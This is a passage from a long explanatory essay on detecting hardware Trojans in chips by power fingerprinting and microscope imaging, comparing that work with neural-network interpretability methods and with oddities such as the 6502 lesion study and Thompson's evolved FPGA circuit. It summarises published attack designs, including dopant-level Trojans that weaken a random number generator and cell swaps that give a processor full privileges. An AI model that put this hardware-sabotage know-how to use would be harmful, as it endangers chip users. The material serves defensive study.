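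4. Run the same inputs on the remaining chips and flag any whose signal doesn't fit the fingerprint.

This can work even if the trigger never fires. UNM's *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), a set of lecture slides from the University of New Mexico, gives a chip's power use as

```
P = (½CV² + QV) · f · N + I · V
```

The first part of a chip's power use comes from gates switching. It depends on their capacitance C, the supply voltage V, the charge Q lost in each switch, the clock frequency f and the amount of switching N. The second part comes from the current I that leaks through gates all the time. A dormant Trojan adds to both, because its trigger has to keep monitoring the chip's signals and every extra gate leaks. An analyst can separate the two parts by changing the clock frequency, which affects only the first.

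Agrawal and colleagues tested the method in simulation, on circuits for the AES and RSA ciphers. Their Trojans ranged from 10% to 0.01% of the circuit's size. They reported detecting Trojans as small as about 0.1% to 0.01%, so their limit was close to the smallest Trojan they tried. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) gives the same range as the typical limit for this kind of test.

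A Trojan of 100 gates in a chip of 10 million gates is ten times smaller than that, at 0.001% of the chip. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledged that finding smaller Trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require changes in chip design.

Other side channels can reveal a dormant Trojan. A gate attached to an existing wire slightly slows that wire's signal, so some researchers compare the delays of thousands of paths through the chip. In *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans*, Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues (2019) aim a radio signal at the chip and measure the reflection, which changes as the transistors switch.

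### Noise that averages out and variation that doesn't

Repeated measurements of the same chip differ because of noise in the instruments and the surroundings. Averaging reduces this noise. If a single measurement has standard deviation σ, the average of n independent measurements has standard deviation σ/√n.

Suppose a chip draws 100 milliwatts (mW), a Trojan adds 0.01 mW, and the noise in a single measurement is 1 mW:

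| Measurements averaged | Remaining noise |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 mW |
| 100 | 0.1 mW |
| 10,000 | 0.01 mW |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 mW |

After a million measurements, the noise is a tenth of the Trojan's contribution. If all clean chips drew exactly 100 mW, the analyst could now find the Trojan easily.

Clean chips don't all draw the same power, because the factory can't make any two transistors exactly alike. Suppose that the true power use of clean chips follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 mW. A million measurements might establish that one chip draws 101.370 mW, but either a clean chip or an infected one could easily draw that much. If the analyst flags every chip above 104 mW, that will include 2.28% of clean chips and 2.30% of infected ones, so the test is useless. Measuring the same chip again doesn't help, because the average converges on that chip's own power use.

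Averaging over many chips does reduce manufacturing variation, but slowly. For the Trojan's 0.01 mW to stand out by three standard errors, the analyst would need about 720,000 clean chips and 720,000 infected ones, and the two groups would have to be alike in every other way. (Researchers who monitor a neural network's activations don't have this problem, since copies of a network have the same weights.)

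A fingerprint reveals a Trojan better than total power does because much of the variation affects a whole chip in the same way. Suppose a typical chip draws 100 mW during one step of the test and 50 mW during another. A chip that runs 2% high draws 102 mW and 51 mW, so the ratio is still 2 to 1. A Trojan that adds 0.01 mW only in the second step changes the ratio by 0.02%, whether the chip runs high or low. Agrawal and colleagues used a more general version of this idea. They identified the patterns of variation among genuine chips, then looked for a Trojan in the part of the signal where those chips hardly differ.

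This fails if the variation isn't uniform across the chip. Transistors in one corner may leak more than those in another, so the ratio also differs between clean chips. If it typically differs by 0.1%, the Trojan's 0.02% effect is hidden again. Du, Narasimhan and colleagues warn in *Self-Referencing* that manufacturing variation can easily mask a Trojan's effect on the supply current, and that the problem grows as transistors shrink.

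One remedy is to measure a smaller part of the chip at a time, so that a Trojan makes up a larger share of the signal. UNM describes an experiment in which Aarestad and colleagues measured the current at four supply points on each of 45 real chips. To imitate Trojans, they used switchable transistors at nine positions, which drew 8 to 62 microamperes. The team detected more of these after correcting for differences in each chip's power wiring. *Experimental Analysis of a Ring Oscillator Network for Hardware Trojan Detection* reports that a network of power sensors built into 40 chips with planted Trojans could detect stealthy Trojans despite variation between chips.

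Tests on real chips are better evidence than simulations. But both teams used chips with built-in detection circuits, and Becker and colleagues point out that a factory could tamper with such circuits too.

### Comparing without a trusted chip

Some methods do without trusted chips by comparing the suspect chips with one another and flagging the outliers. This works only if some of the chips are clean. It fails if the factory puts the Trojan into its masks, because every chip then has it.

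A method that Ismari and colleagues presented in 2016 suits that case better. According to UNM, it measures path delays with an on-chip timer accurate to about 25 trillionths of a second and averages each delay over many chips. Random variation averages towards zero, while a delay caused by a Trojan in every chip remains. The analyst compares the averages with a single simulation of the intended design. If only a few chips contain the Trojan, averaging dilutes its effect. The simulation must also be accurate, and Becker and colleagues caution that circuit simulations often aren't accurate enough to replace a trusted chip.

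Imaging also works without a trusted chip, but it requires a trusted layout. The most recent results without a trusted chip, from 2026, come from a new analysis of images that another team published in 2023.

### Photographing 3.4 million cells

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tested imaging on four chips from successive manufacturing generations, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm). Newer generations have smaller numbers and smaller transistors. One group planted changes in the chips, and another searched for them without knowing where they were.

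Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the first group changed the design files instead of the chips because the chips already existed. The comparison works the same way whether the chip or the file was altered. The group made ten changes at random positions in each file. In four places, it replaced a filler cell, which only fills a gap between working cells, with a logic cell. In the other six, it replaced one logic cell with another of the same size.

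The searchers ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until they reached the cells, then photographed the cells in thousands of overlapping images. A program stitched the images together, lined the result up with the layout and cut out a picture of every cell. To find added logic, it looked for vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots in logic cells but not in filler cells. To find replacements, it compared each cell with a reference picture of the type named in the layout.

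| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Computing time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

The search found 37 of the 40 changes, each of which affected a single cell among hundreds of thousands. Power fingerprinting can't detect changes nearly this small. The search also produced 517 false alarms, or about 150 per million cells. Dust or debris caused 161 of them. Only one in 15 of the 554 flagged cells was a real change, but a person can check that many pictures in an afternoon.

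Inspectors can check photographs of a chip against its layout, which specifies the cell that belongs in each position. Detectors that search a netlist without a golden reference rely on guesses about what is suspicious, so they produce many more false alarms.

The areas of interest on these chips measured only about 1 to 2 square millimetres. If imaging time grows in proportion to area, a 28 nm chip of 100 square millimetres would take one microscope about five months. The method also checks only the type and position of each cell, so the analyst would have to image the metal layers above as well to find a Trojan that rewires cells without changing them. It would also miss a Trojan that is already in the layout, because the chip would match the layout.

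### Cells that look the same

Puschner and colleagues suggested that a better microscope and better algorithms could close the gap at 28 nm. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, tested this idea on the same images. They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias. For each type of cell, they aligned up to 50 examples from the chip and kept the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed specks and other accidents. They then scored the similarity of two cells as

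```
similarity = vias that match / all distinct via positions in the two cells
```

If two cells have 16 via positions between them and 12 match, the score is 0.75. The program flags a cell if another type fits it clearly better than the type named in the layout. A speck of dust tends to lower the score for every type equally, so it is less likely to cause a false alarm.

This method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the earlier search had missed. The table compares false alarms for replaced cells:

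| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puschner and colleagues | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Dorschel and colleagues | 30 | More than 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

Dorschel and colleagues say their method reduced false alarms on three of the four chips, but by their own count it did so on only two. At 65 nm, it mistook bright flaws in the images for vias. They recommend using it together with the earlier method, because the earlier method handles such flaws better.

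The planted changes were random, but a real attacker would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues compared all cells of equal width and found five pairs at 28 nm with different functions but identical via patterns. The 90 nm and 40 nm chips had one such pair each, and the closest pair at 65 nm scored 0.97. Most of these pairs are opposites, such as XOR and XNOR, or an inverter and a buffer (which passes its input on unchanged), so swapping one for the other inverts a signal without moving any wires.

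To show the danger, they altered the layout of the open-source Ibex processor. Two swaps at 28 nm, or three at 65 nm, were enough to make the processor run every program with full privileges. They never manufactured these chips, and the Trojan had no trigger, so testing whether an ordinary program could access protected memory would have revealed it. A Trojan triggered by a rare condition would need considerably more swaps.

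A sharper image of the same layer can't distinguish two cells whose vias are in identical places, but designers can avoid using such cells. When Dorschel and colleagues set the design software not to use any of the nine cell types in the five identical pairs, the chip's area increased by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced.

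### Trojans that change only the doping

In 2013, Becker and colleagues designed a Trojan that changes only a chip's dopants, the impurities that make a region of silicon n-type or p-type and so determine how a transistor behaves. Every wire and outline on the chip stays the same.

Their simplest example is an inverter. One of its transistors connects the output to the supply voltage when the input is 0, and the other connects it to ground when the input is 1. If the factory puts n-type dopant where the first transistor should have p-type, the output stays connected to the supply. If it also puts p-type dopant at the second transistor's ground contact, the output can no longer connect to ground, and the inverter outputs 1 whatever its input.

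They applied the same technique to a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator encrypts a secret 128-bit value c with a secret 128-bit key K:

```
r = AES_K(c)
```

The Trojan fixes every bit of K and all but n bits of c at values the attacker knows, so the attacker has only 2^n possible outputs to try instead of 2^128. With n = 32, that is about 4 billion, which a computer can try quickly. The output still looks random because AES scrambles even similar inputs thoroughly. It passed both the generator's own self-test and a standard set of statistical tests.

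Becker and colleagues assumed that an analyst couldn't practically see the dopants across a large chip. A year later, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope can distinguish them. Sugawara's team polished a 180 nm test chip down to the metal contacts that touch the silicon. The microscope's beam charges the surface. A contact that leads to a large conducting region looks bright because it can draw electrons from that region, which keeps the contact's voltage low, while a contact that leads to a small region looks dark. The size of the region depends on the doping, and each of the four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon had a different brightness.

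However, the analyst must image an additional layer, and distinguishing all four combinations took four times the magnification, which can require up to 16 times as many pictures. Sugawara and colleagues estimated that a 15,000-gate AES circuit on their chip would take 77 pictures at the lower magnification, so it could take over 1,200 at the higher one. They showed that dopant-level Trojans are visible in principle, but their chip had much larger transistors than Puschner's. Dorschel and colleagues expect dopant-sensitive imaging of a whole chip to be costly and difficult.

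The test chip used hidden doping to protect its circuits from copying. An analyst who can find a dopant-level Trojan can also read such circuits, which weakens this protection for designers.

### Whether one clean chip vouches for the others

| | Side-channel fingerprinting | Imaging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compares the chip with | Trusted chips, or sometimes a simulation | A trusted layout |
| Can miss | Trojans whose effect is smaller than the manufacturing variation | Cells that look alike, and changes in layers or doping that the analyst didn't image |
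| Cost | Low for each chip, once the fingerprint exists | Days of microscope time, with equipment that can cost millions of dollars |
| Destroys the chip | No | Yes |
| Covers | Every chip measured | Only the chips taken apart, unless the rest are identical |

Imaging is much more sensitive, but it destroys the chip. A clean result is evidence about the remaining chips only if the factory made them all from the same masks and nobody swapped any afterwards. Masks are expensive, so an attacker at the factory has a reason to put the Trojan in every chip, and one careful inspection might then expose it. An attacker who can slip altered chips into a shipment doesn't need to alter them all, so the inspected chips may be clean. Becker and colleagues mention a broker charged in 2010 with selling counterfeit chips, many of them meant for military and safety-critical systems.

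If a share p of the chips contains a Trojan and the analyst takes apart n chips at random, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of picking at least one infected chip, the analyst must destroy 29 chips if 10% of the whole batch is infected, and 299 if 1% is. This assumes that the analyst always recognises the Trojan in the images.

Agrawal and colleagues combine the two tests to avoid much of this cost. They use imaging to establish that a few chips are clean, then fingerprinting to check that the others behave like them. The chips that the customer uses are only fingerprinted, so the method could catch a substituted chip with a large extra circuit but would probably miss one with two swapped cells.

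### FinFETs and newer transistors

The newest chip in Puschner's study belongs to a generation from about 2010. Since then, manufacturers have changed the shape of the transistor twice. In a FinFET, which arrived around 2012, current flows through a thin upright fin with the gate wrapped around three sides. In a gate-all-around transistor, which arrived around 2022, the gate surrounds the channel completely.

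Inspecting a chip for Trojans requires the same preparation and imaging as extracting its netlist, so the gap in published work that Karadağ and colleagues found matters here too. They found four papers on FinFET chips and none on gate-all-around chips. They conclude that nobody can properly verify chips from current generations, though they can judge only from public work.

Smaller transistors make the work harder. Halving the width of the smallest detail quadruples the number of pixels needed for the same area, and a speck of dust covers more cells. The cells may also become more alike. Dorschel and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.35 to 0.37 between cells with different functions on the three older chips, and 0.5 on the 28 nm chip. They predict the trend will continue because tighter layouts are more regular. That is plausible, but they had only one cell library from each generation.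 They also mention a 55 nm library in which another team found no identical via patterns, so the choice of library may matter as much as transistor size.

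## Modularity in designed circuits and in trained networks

Without a layout to check against, an analyst of a flat netlist first has to find the parts of the design, which assumes that it has parts. People call this property modularity, but they use the word for three different things:

- Structural modularity means that the components fall into groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups.
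- Functional modularity means that each group does its own job, so an analyst can explain or remove one without having to understand the others.
- Intended modularity means that the groups match boundaries a designer drew, such as the modules in RTL.

In chips, the modules a designer defines often match the divisions by function and by wiring, because designers tend to draw boundaries around functions and keep the number of wires between modules small. But the arithmetic unit in oc8051 is a single design module that adds, subtracts, rotates and negates. In the repeated-addition multiplier, a designer would treat the counter as part of the datapath, although its wires form a loop with the state machine. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) cautions that modularity in graph theory differs in important ways from modularity in engineering.

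### Normalised cut

Normalised cut, or n-cut, measures structural modularity. Treat each gate as a point and each wire between two gates as an edge. A gate's degree is its number of edges, or their total weight if some count for more than others. For a division into groups,

```
n-cut = sum over all groups of
        (weight of edges leaving the group / sum of degrees in the group)
```

A low score means few edges cross between groups. If the connections were unrelated to the groups, k equal groups would score about k − 1.

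For example, a circuit might have two blocks of three gates each, with every gate connected to the other two in its block and one wire joining the blocks. The degrees in each block add up to 7, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29.

Now suppose that each block has a gate that computes x XOR y from the same two inputs, as an adder and a comparator might, and that the extra wire connects to neither gate. A synthesis tool can delete one of these gates and connect the other to both blocks. Five gates remain, and the best division into two groups scores 3/9 + 3/5, or 0.93. The circuit behaves as before, but its structural modularity is almost gone. The shared gate fits equally well in either group.

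### What synthesis leaves behind

Repeated columns, standard components, flip-flops and shared control signals are other traces of the design, and they mostly survive this kind of merging. For example, the columns of an adder still resemble one another when a comparator also uses one of their gates.

None of these traces requires dense connections within a module, and analysts seem to get more from them than from structural modularity. DANA and LOCA group flip-flops by data flow and control signals, and LOCA reports no success with general-purpose graph algorithms. In the iPhone's Maggie chip, one strongly connected component contained over 5,000 gates, yet analysts still recovered the algorithm. A system can therefore be readable despite scoring badly on a graph measure, provided it has enough repetition and convention.

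### Clusters of neurons

*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) applied n-cut to neural networks. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues extended the work to more kinds of network. They treated each neuron as a point and the absolute value of each weight as the strength of an edge, and used an approximate algorithm to search for 12 groups with a low n-cut. Because a few large weights can create clusters by chance, they compared the trained network with copies whose weights had been shuffled within each layer.

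Their basic networks had four hidden layers and learned to classify small pictures of digits or clothes. Before training, the n-cut was between 10.2 and 10.4, a little below the 11 expected for 12 arbitrary groups, and training usually lowered it. Whether a network was also more clusterable than its shuffled copies depended on how they trained it. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, helped. In small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across a whole image, pruning weak weights didn't help. Six larger image classifiers trained by other researchers were all more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies. One of them, Inception-V3, had a particularly low n-cut, which Filan and colleagues attribute to its modular design.

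One experiment tested whether clusterability is linked to function. Some networks saw two digits side by side and had to give the last digit of their sum, so they could process the two halves separately. Others saw two examples of the same digit and had to name it. Measured against their shuffled copies, the addition networks were more clusterable than the others, but their n-cuts were no lower. The method uses only weights, so it can find a group of neurons without showing what the group does.

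### Neurons, attention heads and layers

Putting each neuron in one group makes sense only if each neuron has one role. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* concludes that networks do not naturally divide into the components of their architecture. Many neurons respond to unrelated things, and so do many attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one position in the text to another. Some representations seem to extend over several layers.

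Superposition would explain much of this, but the evidence in large models is indirect. If networks overlap features because they have too few neurons, then using different neurons for different inputs should reduce the overlap. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) tested this on mixture-of-experts models, which split parts of the network into many smaller networks, called experts. A router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few experts. The team measured how well a single neuron could predict the presence of each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech. The best neurons in mixture-of-experts models predicted concepts better than the best neurons in ordinary models, and they did best in models that used the smallest share of their experts at a time.

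This fits superposition, but the comparison favours the experts because the team chose the best result from every expert in every layer and tested each expert only on tokens the router had already sent to it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* leaves open whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally right or only useful in practice.

### Sparse dictionaries

A sparse dictionary is an attempt to separate overlapping features. It approximates a layer's activations h as a combination of a few directions from a long list:

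```
h ≈ b + D z
```

The columns of D are the directions, b is a constant, and the entries of z measure how strongly each direction is present. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and a z that is mostly zeros. D usually has far more columns than h has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives, while a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input.

Researchers have found many directions with a recognisable meaning this way, but the reconstruction loses a lot of information. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-direction dictionary, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of the computation used to train GPT-4.

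It's also unclear whether the network itself uses the directions as units. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested dictionaries on artificial data with known features. Three of the four designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. On real language models, dictionaries with frozen, random parts did as well as fully trained ones on standard tests, so a good score is weak evidence that a dictionary has found real features.

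Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and argue that researchers should distinguish recovering true features from describing what a feature responds to, identifying a computation the network performs, and being useful for a task. Even an edit that successfully changes the network's answer can mislead, because it may work by a route the network doesn't normally use. Similarly, someone who forces a Trojan's trigger wire to 1 changes what the chip does but learns little about its normal operation.

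Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. In the late layers of most models they examined, these copies made up roughly half or more of all feature activations. They also trained transcoders of different sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, training each size twice from different random starting values. In the transcoder with about 32,000 features, 9,800 features had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. In the transcoder with a million features, only 22,000, or about 2%, had a match.

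These results suggest that neurons are more interpretable than their reputation implies, at least when they are strongly active. Their meanings become more mixed at weaker activations. Neurons also miss fine distinctions. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the chosen transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 76% of the time, while the chosen neuron almost never did.

### Parameter decomposition

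Activations correspond to the bits on a chip's wires, so a dictionary of activations doesn't describe the mechanism that produces them. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights into components. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes two early versions, which look for components that add up to the original network, with only a few active on any one input.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a newer version to a complete, if small, language model with 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

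```
W ≈ u1 v1ᵀ + u2 v2ᵀ + u3 v3ᵀ + ...
```

Each component detects one direction, v, in its input and writes one direction, u, to its output. A second network predicts which components matter for each token. Training weakens or removes the rest in many combinations, including those chosen to do the most damage, and penalises any change in the model's output. Removing them all at once would be too easy a test, because two components with large individual effects might cancel out and seem unnecessary.

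About 10,000 components remained in use, with an average of 205 needed per token. In a separate test, the number in use stayed almost the same when the method had up to eight times the capacity, whereas transcoders used nearly all of their extra capacity. This is some evidence that the components reflect the network and not just the size of the decomposition.

The table shows how much of the original training a model would need to predict text as well as the decomposed model does:

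| Components in operation | Equivalent share of training |
| --- | --- |
| All | 82% |
| Important ones, with the others weakened at random | 27% |
| Only those with some predicted importance | 12% |

The supposedly unimportant components can still matter. Removing the most harmful combination found by a 20-step search changed the model's predictions moderately, by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence. A 320-step search found a combination that raised this to 40, so the output bore little relation to the original. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but they argue that requiring it for every combination could rule out good explanations.

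In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied the approach to larger models, up to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3-8B, though they evaluated only one weight matrix in each. They tie each component to a feature of the activations and train the components to reproduce the matrix's output. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, a language model judge picked the odd example out of a component's set 62% of the time, compared with 20%, no better than chance, for Bushnaq and colleagues' method. Cao and colleagues' components are easier to describe, but they dropped the requirement that unimportant components be removable in any combination, so there is less assurance that the components are separate mechanisms.

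### Networks trained with sparse weights

A developer can also make a network easier to divide by training it differently. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its ability to do the task. The part that remained was about one-sixteenth the size of what remained after pruning an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

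The first circuit closes a string with the matching quotation mark, using 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

A second circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long enough list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar capability. Correctly predicting a failure that nobody had designed into the test is stronger evidence for the explanation than a plausible label.

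Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match leading models. Explaining each circuit took a researcher about a day, and in harder tasks some nodes still had several roles.

Olah argued that once features are understandable, an analyst can read each parameter as a connection between two of them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports this for sparse models, where a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights made sense individually, unlike in an ordinary model.

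### The modules that designers give a network

Neural networks, like chips, have designed modules, since engineers choose the layers, attention heads and experts before training begins. Engineers also build in repetition. A language model applies the same weights at every position in the text, much as an adder repeats one small circuit for every bit. An analyst can compare the adder's copies to see that they belong together, but a network stores the repeated weights only once, so it has no copies to compare.

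The boundaries between attention heads are easy to see, but functions can cross them. In Bushnaq and colleagues' model, attention to the previous few tokens came largely from one pair of components that spanned several heads. Taking out that pair's contribution removed the behaviour from all of those heads.

Evidence that experts specialize by subject is mixed. Herbst and colleagues describe them as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert, then sorted features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 features in one group, while 20 random features would fall into about 16.6 groups. The experts' features fell into an average of 11.3 groups for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE,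 so experts were typically more coherent than chance but far from having a single subject. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that stays in use across subjects.

These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because an expert that performs one operation on many subjects could look coherent to Herbst's team and scattered to Lasy's. Lasy and colleagues also point out that developers usually train the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts, which works against specialisation by subject. If a batch of text covers only a few subjects, the router has to split each subject among many experts.

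Training can also produce regularities that no engineer specified. Many language models develop an attention head that looks mainly at the previous token, and the neuron-like features in transcoders tend to recur across training runs. Gao and colleagues think it plausible that sparse and ordinary models share common circuit patterns. If so, researchers could build a library of these patterns, as chip analysts do with adders. The evidence so far covers only a few patterns.

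### Shared gates and overlapping features

A gate shared by an adder and a comparator is a little like a neuron that responds to two unrelated features, in that neither fits in a single module. But the gate has one meaning, since both blocks use the same bit, x XOR y. An analyst can undo the sharing by giving each block its own copy of the gate, without changing what the circuit does. Copying the neuron doesn't separate its features, because each copy still responds to both.

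Superposition also introduces errors. Suppose two neurons represent three features, A, B and C, as directions 120 degrees apart. The next layer measures how far the activation points in each direction and replaces negative results with zero:

| Features present | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

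The network reads a single feature perfectly, but two features that occur together weaken each other, and three cancel out. This works well enough if the features seldom occur together. A synthesis tool can't accept errors on rare inputs, because its circuit has to be right for every input.

The multiply-and-add units in Maggie are a closer parallel, since each does different jobs at different times. Lasy and colleagues suggest that an expert may also apply unrelated operations to different kinds of input. In Maggie, however, control wires select the operation, and the analysts could read the wires' values at every clock tick. A network need not have a separate signal showing which meaning of a neuron applies. The analyst may have to infer it from the other neurons, many of which also have several meanings.

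## Circuits that lie between chips and neural networks

An ordinary chip differs from an ordinary neural network in three ways at once: people designed it, it consists of logic gates, and nobody trained it. If chips turn out to be easier to understand, comparing the two can't show which of these differences is responsible. Four unusual systems combine the properties differently:

| System | Designed by people | Made of logic gates | Trained or evolved |
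| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6502 processor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thompson's tone detector | No | Yes, though they don't behave as logic | Evolved |
| Differentiable logic-gate network | Only its overall layout | Yes | Trained |
| Jane Street's neural network | Yes | No | No |

### Neuroscience methods on a 6502 processor

The MOS 6502, a processor from 1975, ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. The Visual6502 group photographed the chip and recovered a netlist of 3,510 transistors, accurate enough to run games in simulation. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) used the simulation to test neuroscience methods on a system that engineers already understand completely.

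Neuroscientists often study a brain region by damaging it and seeing which abilities are lost. Jonas and Kording applied this method to a chip, disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall still displayed their first picture.

| Result of disabling one transistor | Transistors |
| --- | --- |
| All three games start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
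| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the stated number of transistors.)

The chip has no "Donkey Kong transistors", even if disabling one of the 186 stops only that game. Suppose that only Donkey Kong uses a certain instruction before its first picture appears. Disabling a transistor that helps decode this instruction would stop only Donkey Kong, although any other program could use the same instruction.

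Jonas and Kording describe the experiment as removing transistors, but they forced each one permanently on. In a 6502 inverter, a transistor that is always on holds the output at 0, while a missing one would leave it at 1, so removing the transistors might have given different counts.

Their other methods had similar problems. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel, but none of the five transistors they show has anything directly to do with brightness. Average activity in different areas of the chip had rhythms like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation. A method that summarised all the activity in six patterns picked out the clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These are real parts of the design, but they explain little about how the processor works.

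Jonas and Kording concluded that the neuroscience methods found interesting structure but didn't reveal the processor's hierarchy, and that more data wouldn't have helped. They said they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. Chip analysts do know this, and Subramanyan and colleagues' tools assigned most of the gates in another small 8-bit processor to modules, largely by searching for standard parts. The netlist was complete in both cases, which suggests that the neuroscience methods failed for lack of good hypotheses about the chip.

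Neuroscientists disagreed about what the result meant for brains. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Anthony Zador largely accepted the criticism of current methods, while Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Sejnowski pointed out that brains are far more redundant than processors and that a processor's software is separate from its hardware.

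The point about software is a serious objection to the transistor experiment. Donkey Kong's rules are in the game's program, so nobody could have found them in the 6502's transistors. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, so in this respect it is more like a brain. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* makes a related argument that engineers deliberately keep each level of a computer independent of the others, so a transistor's activity reveals little about the game on the screen. Training adjusts the whole network according to its final output, which may tie its internal activity more closely to the outside world. The essay cites the many recognisable features that researchers have found in language models, which are a good reason not to expect the same methods to fail equally badly on neural networks. But it denies that these methods fully explain the mechanism,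 and a neuron that follows some property of the input could mislead an analyst just as the brightness transistors did.

In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster defends a more active approach. An experimenter could control the inputs of one transistor and observe its output, then do the same for a gate, an adder and larger modules. This would probably work on a 6502, but the experimenter has to know where each module begins and ends. Benster notes that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has such a hierarchy.

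### A circuit that evolved on an FPGA

Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit rather than designing it, and first presented the work at a 1996 conference. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) explains that the circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 0 volts for one and 5 volts for the other. It could use 100 cells in a corner of an FPGA, but no clock and no outside parts for measuring time. This looked close to impossible, because a signal passes through a cell in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat.

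The settings of the 100 cells took up 1,800 bits. A program started with 50 random settings and improved them as follows:

1. It loaded each setting onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones and scored how much the average output differed between the two frequencies.
2. It kept the best setting unchanged.
3. It made 49 new settings by combining good ones and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each.

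The program repeated this for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. The last visible errors disappeared at around generation 4,100.

To find which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every wire path to the output. About half the circuit was on no such path. A program then fixed the outputs of randomly chosen cells at 0 or 1 and left them fixed if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells remained unfixed, and some had no path to the output. One sent its result to no other cell, yet fixing its value badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

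An analyst working from the netlist would delete these cells as useless and end up with a circuit that doesn't work. A netlist describes a chip fully only if the designer has followed certain rules, such as using a clock to give every gate time to settle at 0 or 1. The scoring didn't reward following such rules, so the transistors inside the gates could act as analogue components, and the circuit came to depend on timing and temperature. It was reliable over the 10 °C range in which it had evolved, but made errors when the chip was hotter or colder. Moving it to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%, but 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

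Later measurements explained more of the circuit. While the input pulse is high, the gates settle at fixed values within about 20 nanoseconds and stay there. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse, the output reflects how long the pulse lasted. The unconnected cells sit beside wires whose delays are critical, and appear to fine-tune those delays. Neither a simulation of the logic nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour. The physical effect that stores the pulse's length remained a guess.

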